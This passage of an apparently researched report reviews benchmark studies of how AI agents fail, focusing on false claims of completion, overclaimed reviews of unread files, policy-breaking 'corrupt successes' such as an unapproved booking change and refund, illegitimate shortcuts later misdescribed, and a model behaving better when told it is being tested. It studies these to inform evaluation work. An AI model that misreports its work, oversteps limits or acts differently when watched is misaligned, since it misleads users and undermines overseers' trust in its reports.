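The minimum share and the minimum number both rise steeply from the weakest models to the middle of the table. A very weak agent rarely gets far enough to produce a convincing wrong result, so an agent that finishes most tasks but gets many of them wrong may produce more finished-looking failures than one that can barely operate its tools. This pattern does not hold at the top of the table. GPT-5 passed more tasks than GPT-4o, but the minimum number fell from 27 to 22 per 100 and the minimum share stayed almost the same. The pass rate also doesn't account for damage to other files. In about one in ten of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed but altered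 a file it should have left alone, such as an outdated copy of the right spreadsheet.

Phone agents differ in a similar way. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps belonging to one fictional user, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Given both a screenshot and a text description of the screen, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a small open model, failed 119 of 133 tasks. In 60 of those failures, it got stuck repeating an action. When asked to set an alarm for 6:45, it made the same swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row and never saved an alarm.

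Five stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google failed 422 times. They used all 50 steps in 51% of these failures, stopped early with less than two-thirds of the task's requirements met in 26%, and stopped early with most of the work done in 23%. In one failure of the last kind, GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare and arrival time for a ride but stopped without pressing the button to request it.

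The stronger models may still have looped in some of the runs that ran out of steps. Jang and colleagues did not count loops separately for these models because their detector also flagged harmless repeated scrolling. With or without a loop, running out of steps is usually an obvious failure, so about half of the stronger models' failures were still fairly easy to notice.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different things went wrong in each failed run. The researchers labelled 310 transcripts from IT-Bench, in which agents investigate faults in computer systems, using MAST, a published list of 14 failure modes. Mean recall below is the benchmark's measure of how much of the correct diagnosis an agent found.

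| Model | Transcripts | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B tended to make a small mistake early and then drift away from the task. In 24% of transcripts it lost track of the earlier conversation, which Gemini 3 Flash never did. Gemini's typical problem was identifying the right signals and then stopping without properly checking its conclusion. Sebin and colleagues regard such isolated failures as easier to diagnose and fix. That is plausible for a developer who has the transcript and knows the run failed. But someone who receives only the answer would probably find a coherent investigation with one bad check at the end harder to distrust than a rambling one.

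In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), 52% to 57% of the stronger models' failures came from leaving out a tool call that the task required. For the weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, the figure was 36% to 40%, and they more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. This fits the proposed shift, because an omission leaves less of a trace than a repetition. But GPT-OSS-120B counts as one of the stronger models there and was the weakest on IT-Bench, so a model's rank depends on the task and on the other models in the comparison.

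Plausible errors can also be concentrated in the weaker models. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) tests six models on manufacturing decisions. Two versions of GPT-4.1 failed in 13 of 24 audited attempts, while the four stronger models failed in 2 of 48. Most of the failures were answers based on incomplete data, and nine simply named the first production cycle on the list. A manager would see such an answer as a specific, well-formed recommendation.

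### What else could explain the difference

A stronger model fails on a different set of tasks than a weaker one. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of 61 tasks, including nine that none of the twelve models solved. Even models with the same score often failed on different tasks. Among four models that each completed 43 tasks, the median overlap between two models' failures was only 20%, excluding tasks that no model solved. Two models' failed runs are therefore rarely directly comparable, even on the same benchmark.

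The direction of this bias isn't obvious. Kwa and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may have led o1 to give up or submit unchecked work more often. In iOSWorld, harder tasks made failures more conspicuous. On tasks within a single app, the stronger models stopped with most of the work done in 48% of failures and ran out of steps in 14%. On tasks that spanned several apps, those figures were 24% and 55%. If the tasks that a better model still fails are mainly longer ones, and the step limit stays the same, a larger share of its failures could be conspicuous.

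Scaffolds and budgets can also change the mix of failures, as METR's switch of scaffold and GPT-5's missing submissions suggest. But some evidence suggests that the mix among leading models doesn't depend entirely on the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 6,028 runs by three leading models on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. Each model ran both in its developer's own scaffold and in a common one. In both cases, the main failures were wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. Finding most of these errors requires checking the work, but the study has no weaker models for comparison.

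The labels in the same study are uncertain. Two people with relevant expertise labelled 200 of the transcripts and agreed with a kappa of 0.66, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge then labelled the rest, and its kappa against the human reference labels was only 0.51. Random labelling errors would mostly make a real difference between two models harder to detect, but a judge that is worse at recognising faults in fluent, well-organised transcripts could create a difference that isn't there.

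Some labels also describe harmless behaviour. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. An agent may have good reason to repeat a step, such as querying the same measurement again to see whether a system has recovered. A fall in repetition from one model to another is therefore an improvement only if the repetition was causing failures.

### A larger share of a smaller number

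Plausible errors can become a larger share of failures even when there are fewer of them, as with the two refund agents compared earlier. The invented results below compare an older and a newer agent on the same 100 tasks.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 40 | 80 |
| Conspicuous failures | 40 | 4 |
| Plausible errors | 20 | 16 |
| Plausible errors as a share of failures | 33% | 80% |
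| Plausible errors as a share of results that look finished | 33% | 17% |

Plausible errors become a larger share of failures whenever they fall by a smaller proportion than conspicuous failures do. Here conspicuous failures fell by 90% and plausible errors by 20%. Even if plausible errors had fallen by 80%, to 4, their share of failures would have risen to 50%. A larger share therefore doesn't show that plausible errors have become more common. Showing that requires the number of plausible errors per task attempted, which can't be calculated from METR's table because it contains a fixed sample of about 30 failures per model.

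The total number of plausible errors can still rise if people use the better agent more. At 16 per 100 tasks, the newer agent makes 20 in 125 tasks, as many as the older one did, and 32 in 200 tasks. Hidden errors would then increase because of the extra work rather than a change in how the agent fails.

The totals also don't show whether the newer agent fails differently on any given task. Suppose it solves everything the older agent solved, plus 40 more tasks, and still fails the remaining 20. The older agent's 60 failures could have been distributed in either of these ways, among others.

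| Older agent's failures | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| On the 40 tasks the newer agent now solves | 36 conspicuous, 4 plausible | 22 conspicuous, 18 plausible |
| On the 20 tasks both agents fail | 4 conspicuous, 16 plausible | 18 conspicuous, 2 plausible |

In both histories, the newer agent has 4 visible failures and 16 plausible errors on those 20 tasks. In history A, the older agent had the same mix on them, and the newer one has only solved other tasks where the older one failed visibly. In history B, the newer agent makes plausible errors on at least 14 tasks where the older one failed visibly. Someone who relied on those visible failures as a warning would be worse off on these tasks, even though the agent has improved overall. To distinguish the two histories, researchers would need to publish how each model's run ended on every task, including those that both models failed.

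## How often do agents say they have finished when they have not?

A false claim of completion is probably the easiest plausible error to measure, because researchers can check the agent's report against a database or the agent's transcript. Published rates range from less than 1% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count and what they divide it by, although models from different developers also differ a lot.

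### Customer service and everyday apps

Advani took 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight recent models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of them as failures, and Advani sorted these by the phrases in each agent's closing message.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
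| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail domains, agents reported success in just under half of their failures, but in telecom they almost never did. Advani suggests this is because the simulated telecom customer can independently check whether the agent has fixed the phone. In the other two domains, only the agent can change the database, and the customer has to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

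This explanation is plausible, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because there is only one domain of this kind, and it produced only 15 false successes. The labelling rule may also have missed some false successes, since several of the phrases it matches concern refunds, bookings and orders, which rarely come up in phone troubleshooting. Missed cases can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%.

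The share of failures reported as successes varied even more between models than between domains. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in 30% to 35%, and the two Gemini 3 models and GLM-5 in roughly 40% to 50%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest share, at 79%, even though it is trained to reason at length before acting. When it falsely reported success, it tended to give reasons why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

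Advani also analysed AppWorld runs by agents built on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from around 2024. Here the label comes from the status each agent recorded, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's prose. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" every time they recorded a status, which made the status uninformative. The other two sometimes recorded failure, but they recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder.

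False success therefore did not begin with highly capable agents. The 75.8% figure leaves out 1,042 runs across the two designs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Such runs are fairly easy to notice. If all of them failed, false successes made up about 49% of failures, close to the figures for newer models in the airline and retail domains.

When the AppWorld agents failed, they falsely reported success more often on easy tasks, in 88% of failures at the lowest of three difficulty levels and 70% at the highest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so many of them seem to have stopped too soon. Agents also reported success in 94.5% of their failures on tasks for the music app Spotify, compared with 65.2% for Amazon, where many tasks involve placing an order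 or making a payment. Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change of this kind.

### Reviews of files that agents never opened

The agents in Advani's data may often have believed their own reports. The overclaims that Smyth and colleagues measured are harder to explain this way, because the agents' own transcripts contradict them.

Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks. The agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, checks a collection of mathematical proofs, audits the security of a billing service, reviews a cloud infrastructure configuration, or decides whether a payments service is ready to ship. Smyth and colleagues didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and all the material for a task fits in each model's context. The instructions also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, which gives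 it an obvious place to report anything it skipped.

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, with 20 runs per task. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

An agent counts as having "touched" a file if it reads even one line unique to that file, including a line that happens to appear in search results. Reading by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts, also counts. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

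In 80.4% of those 774 incomplete reviews, the report was misleading. In 409, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 213 it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in the other 152. An LLM judge decided what the agent had claimed in each report. LLM judges did poorly at spotting false successes in Advani's data, but this judge had an easier task because it also received a list of the files that the agent had and hadn't touched.

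The table compares the models. The last two columns are shares of incomplete reviews, and the final one counts only explicit false claims.

| Model | Touched every file | Misleading, of all runs | Misleading, of incomplete reviews | Explicit false claim, of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% | 74% |
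| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 75% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 74% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 56% | 95% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 62% | 76% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 39% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 57% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 47% | 82% | 74% |

A model's rank depends heavily on whether one counts omissions. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews it did not mention that it had left material unread. When Opus 5 left material unread, it always either said so or falsely claimed to have read everything.

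In a further 1,200 runs with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often incomplete reviews were misleading. But more capable models can mislead users less often overall, because they finish more of the work. In the table, Fable 5 touched every file almost twice as often as Sonnet 5, and it gave 40 misleading reports per 100 runs, compared with 62 for Sonnet 5. Both models are from the same generation, so we can't infer from this comparison whether a successor to either would report its gaps more honestly.

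Smyth and colleagues used the same 1,200 runs to test delegation, requiring agents to use subagents in half of them and prohibiting it in the other half. Requiring subagents raised the share of complete reviews in both families. It didn't make the remaining incomplete reviews more honest, and in the Claude family they were misleading more often. With delegation, between 83% and 100% of each model's incomplete reviews didn't disclose the gap. Part of the problem may be that the main agent passes subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can do this.

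### What a false claim of full review hides

An unread file may not contain anything important. To test whether what agents left unread mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find each one.

| What the agent did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
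| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The main problem was incomplete reading, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The false claim presumably didn't cause the misses.

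The agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect. This does not show that honest agents do worse reviews, and it is not a reason to prefer agents that wrongly claim to have finished. When an agent says it did not open some files, the user can open them or ask it to continue. If the agent instead says the review was complete, the user may ship the payments service without knowing about the missed defects.

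Touching a file also doesn't mean reading all of it. Only 19.3% of runs read every line that was unique to one file, and about 18% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of those lines. Under a stricter definition, some of the "complete" reviews would have counted as overclaims. But an experienced human reviewer might also search a folder selectively, which can be sensible if the report describes it accurately.

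The main limitation is that five tasks can't represent agents' work in general, and these five were designed to be demanding. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The 80.4% is best read as a rate for long, tedious reviews that the agent has left unfinished.

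### What developers notice in real sessions

Benchmarks don't show how often people run into false reports in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used an agent in a code editor and others from the command line. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates as unsupported, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

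The agent misreported the status of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically it said that a feature, a test run or a deployment had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of these cases the agent also violated an explicit constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when it clearly had not. False reports were more common than faulty code (17.82%), although one episode could have several labels.

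That works out at about 3,600 episodes, or roughly 18 per 100 sessions. The number of affected sessions is lower, because one session can contain several episodes. The episode count excludes false reports that the developer didn't notice, or noticed and fixed without comment. Developers are especially likely to miss errors that look correct. They had all made their logs public, so they may not be typical users.

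Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved false reports rose. This is consistent with the shift from conspicuous to plausible failures in real use, but developers also moved towards command-line agents during the period, which weakens the evidence.

| | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
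| Share of episodes with a false report | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Approximate false reports per 100 user messages | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The last row multiplies the first two. Command-line sessions have a higher share of false reports but about half as many per message. As these sessions become more common, the overall share of false reports rises and the overall rate of episodes falls, even if neither type of agent changes. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two types separately, the share of false reports still rose in both, but neither trend was statistically significant.

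Counting per message may also make command-line agents look better than they are, because developers tend to give them larger pieces of work. A single message can start a long run, in which more can go wrong and the developer has fewer chances to notice. The study also can't show that better models caused the trend, because most of the logs don't record which model was running, and nearly all the responses in the rest came from Claude models.

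### What system cards report from one model to the next

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains the most direct comparison across successive models. It describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one new model with two levels of safeguards. For the comparison, Anthropic ran an automated classifier over episodes from each model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The classifier flags an episode if the agent's final report contradicts what it did.

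In training environments that all the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison. Later models had rates of 0.16% to 0.30%. Mythos 5.1 had a rate of 0.18%, about 70% lower than Opus 4.6. Most of the fall came early, and the recent models have similar rates.

This is good evidence of an improvement, since the tasks and the classifier stayed the same. It's less clear what improved. The rate is the product of two quantities:

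false reports per run = (share of runs that fail) × (share of failures that the agent misreports)

If we assume for simplicity that every false report comes from a failed run, a newer model that fails half as often will have half the rate of false reports, even if it is no more honest about its failures. To reach the observed 70% drop, the share of failures it misreports would also have to fall by about 39%. Anthropic doesn't separate these two effects. Users benefit from both, but only misreporting a smaller share of failures makes the report of a failed run more trustworthy.

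The true rate is probably higher than 0.18%, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. Training tasks may also differ a good deal from what users ask for, so the rate in actual use may not be the same.

Anthropic also ran a behavioural audit, in which one model put another through about 4,100 simulated investigations and a judge model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 claimed less often than earlier models that a task was complete, successful or verified when it wasn't. But it was less honest in another respect, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

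A model can look much more honest in one test than in another. Fable 5, released before Fable 5.1, contradicted its own actions in about 0.20% of its training episodes. According to Digital Applied (2026), a secondhand summary of the model's system card, it was dishonest in 4.6% of cases in a test of code summaries, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, it falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the model probably has little to hide in most training episodes but a lot to hide when it has left a long review unfinished. Fable 5 still made false claims about file reviews despite its large improvement on code summaries, which suggests that developers may reduce the behaviour in the situations they test without eliminating it elsewhere.

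OpenAI's figures don't show a similar fall. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a simulation in which OpenAI tested how GPT-5.6 would behave in real use. OpenAI reported higher rates of misaligned behaviour than for earlier models, though the rates were still low. This behaviour sometimes included lying to users, but it also included exceeding their instructions and getting around restrictions, so the increase doesn't establish that false completion claims became more common.

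After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to reduce such claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training an agent to admit that it couldn't do a task may not teach it to admit that it did only part of one.

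The newest models may behave better when they recognise a test, which is a further reason to be cautious about them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of experiments with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. On a benchmark that tempts agents to take illegitimate shortcuts, Fable 5.2 took them in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model.

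In some runs, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut and then said its solution used different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected a fault in the graders. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

In an experiment that used a single test environment, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a sentence was added saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment measured shortcuts, not false reports. But if newer models also report more honestly when they think someone is testing them, falling rates of false reports in tests will overstate the improvement that users see.

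Some of the problem also persists in a milder form. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists ending a turn before the work is done as a behaviour developers may encounter. An agent that stops early and says so has failed honestly, and the user can tell it to carry on.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Similarly, a model answering a factual question from memory can say that it doesn't know, which is an honest failure, or guess, which produces either a correct answer or a plausible error. Scores that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones favour guessing.

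Anthropic's tests show that this tendency can change in a different direction from false completion claims. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, it falls when incorrect answers increase by more than correct ones.

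| Out of 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 58 |
| Wrong | 10 | 19 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 23 |
| Correct minus wrong | 40 | 39 |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 17% | 25% |

The newer model answers more questions correctly, whether from knowledge or by guessing, but users have more reason to doubt any given answer. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its latest model makes fewer false claims about finished tasks and more false statements of fact, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

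### What a claim of completion is worth

When an agent says it has finished a task, the user wants to know how likely that claim is to be false. Rough estimates from the benchmark data differ greatly from the shares of failures that researchers usually publish.

| Setting | Share of failures reported as success | Share of success claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, the two designs that sometimes admitted failure | 76% | 71% |
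| τ²-bench, airline and retail | 47% | At least 12% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 3% | At least 0.4% |
| OverclaimBench, explicit claims of a full review | 53% | At least 53% |

The AppWorld figure comes directly from the agents' records. Agents in the two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records were false. The τ²-bench figure assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and the OverclaimBench figure assumes that every agent that touched all the files claimed a full review. Both figures are minimums, because if some of those agents made no such claim, there were fewer true claims and the false ones make up a larger share.

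A claim of success is about six times as likely to be false in AppWorld as in the airline and retail tasks, although the share of failures reported as success is less than twice as high. This is mostly because the older agents in AppWorld failed far more often, completing about 24% of the runs in which they recorded a status, while the newer agents completed 78% of the airline and retail tasks. An agent's usual success rate on similar work is therefore often a better guide to whether its report is true than how often it admits failure. OverclaimBench shows that strong models' claims can also be unreliable for this reason, since models that handle many tasks well left most of its reviews unfinished.

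The 71% and 12% figures come from benchmarks with different tasks, agent designs and ways of recording a claim, so the drop between them doesn't measure progress. The evidence also doesn't show that agents have become more likely to misreport a failure when one occurs. Agents built on 2024 models already did so very often, and in Advani's data the rate ranges from 13% to 79% among models available at the same time. The clearest improvement is the fall in false reports per training episode in Claude models. False claims per task can reasonably be expected to fall elsewhere as agents complete more of their work, but the OpenAI results are a reason not to assume this happens with every release.

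## What is wrong with work that looks finished?

An agent that wrongly reports success has usually done some work, and the result often looks right. The agent may have solved a different problem from the one the user gave it, or produced the right kind of file or record with the wrong contents. Sometimes the result is correct, but the agent used a faulty method to reach it. A check that catches one of these errors can easily miss another.

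### Solving a different problem

Often the agent has misread a requirement or left one out. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) sorted 2,980 failures from ten combinations of model and scaffold, which each attempted 45 hard command-line tasks eight times.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 38.4% |
| Left out a stated requirement | 28.8% |
| Missed a stated numerical threshold | 22.1% |
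| Worked once, but broke when operations overlapped or ran again | 9.0% |
| Delivered nothing usable | 1.8% |

In a task on clinical trial data, the agent chose the right rule for flagging medical events that emerge during treatment, but applied it to a different population from the one in the trial's protocol and wrote "Y" where the answer was "N".

In another task, the agent worked on a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Such a database marks each deletion so a copy that missed it can't bring the old value back. The agent's code never checked those marks, and a deleted entry reappeared. All 14 of the agent's end-to-end tests had passed, but none involved a copy that had missed a deletion. The agent wrote the tests with the same understanding of the task as the code, so they couldn't reveal what it had overlooked.

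The percentages need independent confirmation because Park works for Turing, a company that sells training and evaluation data. Turing had also reviewed each task for a particular trap, and Park classified failures partly by that trap, so the percentages depend on which traps the tasks contained.

But the same kinds of error appear in a benchmark from a different group. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gave agents 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim or editing a video. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must add approved purchases to a workbook while new chat messages keep changing the budget and the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the workbook's structure but missed one colleague's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. The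 user would have to compare the workbook with the chat or the original file to find either mistake.

Agents also replaced the tasks they were given with easier ones. One task called for a "Morph" transition, a feature of presentation software that animates the objects on one slide into those on the next. GPT-5.5 rendered the animation as a series of frames, and Opus 4.7 produced approximate pictures. In a video-editing task, GPT-5.5 aimed for a video that resembled the target instead of building the editable timeline the task required. Such substitutes may satisfy someone who only watches the result, but not a colleague who has to edit it later.

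A related error is replacing a missing item with a similar one, as the models in Roig's office tasks did when something in the request didn't exist. Suppose the customer with the faulty lamp asks to exchange it for a blue one, and the shop has no blue lamps. An agent that orders a green one and writes "your replacement lamp is on its way" has made a plausible error. The same substitution might have been good service if the agent had told the customer the lamp was green and asked before ordering it.

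### The right format with the wrong contents

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts. Agents read the dimensions from the drawing and built something that looked like the bracket. GPT-5.5 exported a plausible file in a standard format for 3D parts, but the geometry was wrong. According to XLANG Lab, this happened because the agents didn't keep track of which dimension belonged to which feature. Someone who opened the file would have to measure the bracket to find the error.

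The benchmark checks an average of about 27 separate points per task, which gives some idea of how close the failed work was to finished. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with its highest reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit, so its failed runs earned about 43% on average. This suggests that many of these results, despite containing a lot of correct work, had gaps that a user might notice quickly. The bracket is a good example of a plausible error but may not be typical of the benchmark's failures.

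No model spent more than 7% of its activity recovering from its own mistakes or fixing them, and some agents noticed a problem but submitted the result anyway.

Checking the format can also give false reassurance. In a forecasting task that Park describes, the agent reported that its file had 2,400 rows, no missing values and sensible levels. All of this was true, but the task also set a limit on the forecast's error. The agent never calculated the error, which was above the limit.

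In other cases, the agent delivers what the user asked for along with something harmful. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* uploaded a software project to a shared site, but the upload included a file that contained a secret access key. A user who checked only whether the project had arrived would not notice the problem.

### Valid tool calls that leave the wrong records

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a system Microsoft built to catch errors in business records. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a model plays the user and a program compares the final database with the expected one. In 30 tasks, an LLM judge also answers narrow questions about the agent's reply, such as whether it mentioned that a request was subject to availability.

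Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. The field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports how often failed runs looked complete. The figures cover 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. A failed run counted as looking complete if it met three conditions:

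- The agent's last message signalled completion and asked no question.
- The agent had called at least one tool that changes records.
- The last tool result contained no explicit error.

By this definition, 67% of the failures looked complete, which is about 44 in every 100 attempts. Even if every successful run also looked complete, 56% of the runs that looked complete had failed. This rate is high partly because only about a third of attempts succeeded. Weak models also contributed more of the failures, so the rate is a poor guide to the best models.

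In 99% of failed runs, the final database differed from the expected one. A field held the wrong value in 78% of failures, the agent made a change nobody had asked for in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%. One run could contain several of these errors.

Li and colleagues also gave each failed run one label for its main problem. "Wrong state update" means that a tool successfully changed the records but the result didn't meet the task's requirements. This label is much rarer among the newer models.

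| Model | Attempts passed | "Tool usage", share of failures | "Wrong state update", share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 67.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 97.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 78.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 96.4% | 2.0% |

Nearly all failed runs left the wrong database, but on average only about 10% have the "wrong state update" label, so most of the wrong databases must come under other labels. These could include "tool usage", which covers every run in which the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, even if it carried on as if the step had worked. A low share of "wrong state update" labels therefore doesn't mean that the newer models rarely leave wrong records.

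If most of the newer models' failures in the table follow a failed lookup or an error message, someone reading the transcript still has a clue, even though the user sees only a normal confirmation.

A correct result on one attempt is also limited evidence that the next will be correct. Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts, but passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks.

### Correct results that broke a rule

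In another ThinkingBox task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller it was done. After Microsoft trained the model on tasks from outside the benchmark, with the database check as its reward, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

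ThinkingBox can catch this violation because the expected database contains an unchanged booking. Comparing databases can't catch corrupt successes, in which the agent commits a violation but still leaves the expected records. Advani points out that corrupt successes don't overlap with false successes, because corrupt successes pass the benchmark and false successes fail it.

Cao and colleagues counted corrupt successes by adding six conditions to τ-bench's own test. The agent must follow the policy and describe it correctly. It must have done what it said it did, and any data it reports must match what its tools returned. It must also respect the customer's stated wishes and answer their questions. The last column below gives the share of passing runs that broke at least one condition.

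| Model | Domain | Passed the benchmark | Also met all six conditions | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The most common violation in the airline domain differed by model. GPT-5 took actions the policy didn't allow, Kimi misstated the policy, and Mistral misreported data, for instance by inventing flight details or miscalculating a refund. In retail, the benchmark's own score ranked Mistral above Kimi, but applying the six conditions put Kimi ahead.

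These percentages don't measure harm, because a misquoted rule counts as much as an unauthorised payment, even though some customers would never be affected by the misquotation. The LLM judge was GPT-5, which may have been lenient with its own runs. The researchers' manual check confirmed most of the violations the judge flagged, but it couldn't show how many the judge had missed.

Some passes were also accidents caused by the benchmark's design. The simulated customer occasionally approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the change.

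GPT-5 had the highest success rate and the fewest corrupt successes, both as a share of its passes and per 100 attempts. With only three models, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it doesn't support the idea that stronger agents succeed by breaking more rules. Stronger agents do still break rules fairly often. *MANTRA* (2026), which checks agents' transcripts against written procedures, tested six models on 285 tasks, and none reached very high compliance.

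### Code that passes its tests

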